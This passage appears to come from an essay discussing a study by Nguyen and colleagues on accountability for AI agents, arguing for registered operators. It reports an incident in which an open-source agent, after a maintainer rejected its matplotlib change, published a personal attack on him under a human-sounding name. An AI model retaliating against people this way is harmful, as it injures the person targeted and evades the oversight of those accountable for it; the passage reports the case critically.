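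They also examined an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used a human-sounding name, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. The agent later posted an apology, then kept submitting changes to other projects. The agent could not mean its apology, and the maintainer had nobody to question about why the attack happened.

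Nguyen and colleagues say that accountability in such situations is unachievable "regardless of effort" unless the arrangement itself changes. This is plausible if the machine is the one that has to answer, since no rule can make it able to understand what it did. In that case, they think, liability without fault can only relocate or contain the problem. But most of their conditions concern people and institutions, and they accept that many of these could be changed. If platforms required every agent to have a registered operator, the maintainer would have known on the first day whom to ask. He could then have found out whether the operator had told the agent to attack him, had ignored signs that it might, or had no reason to expect it.
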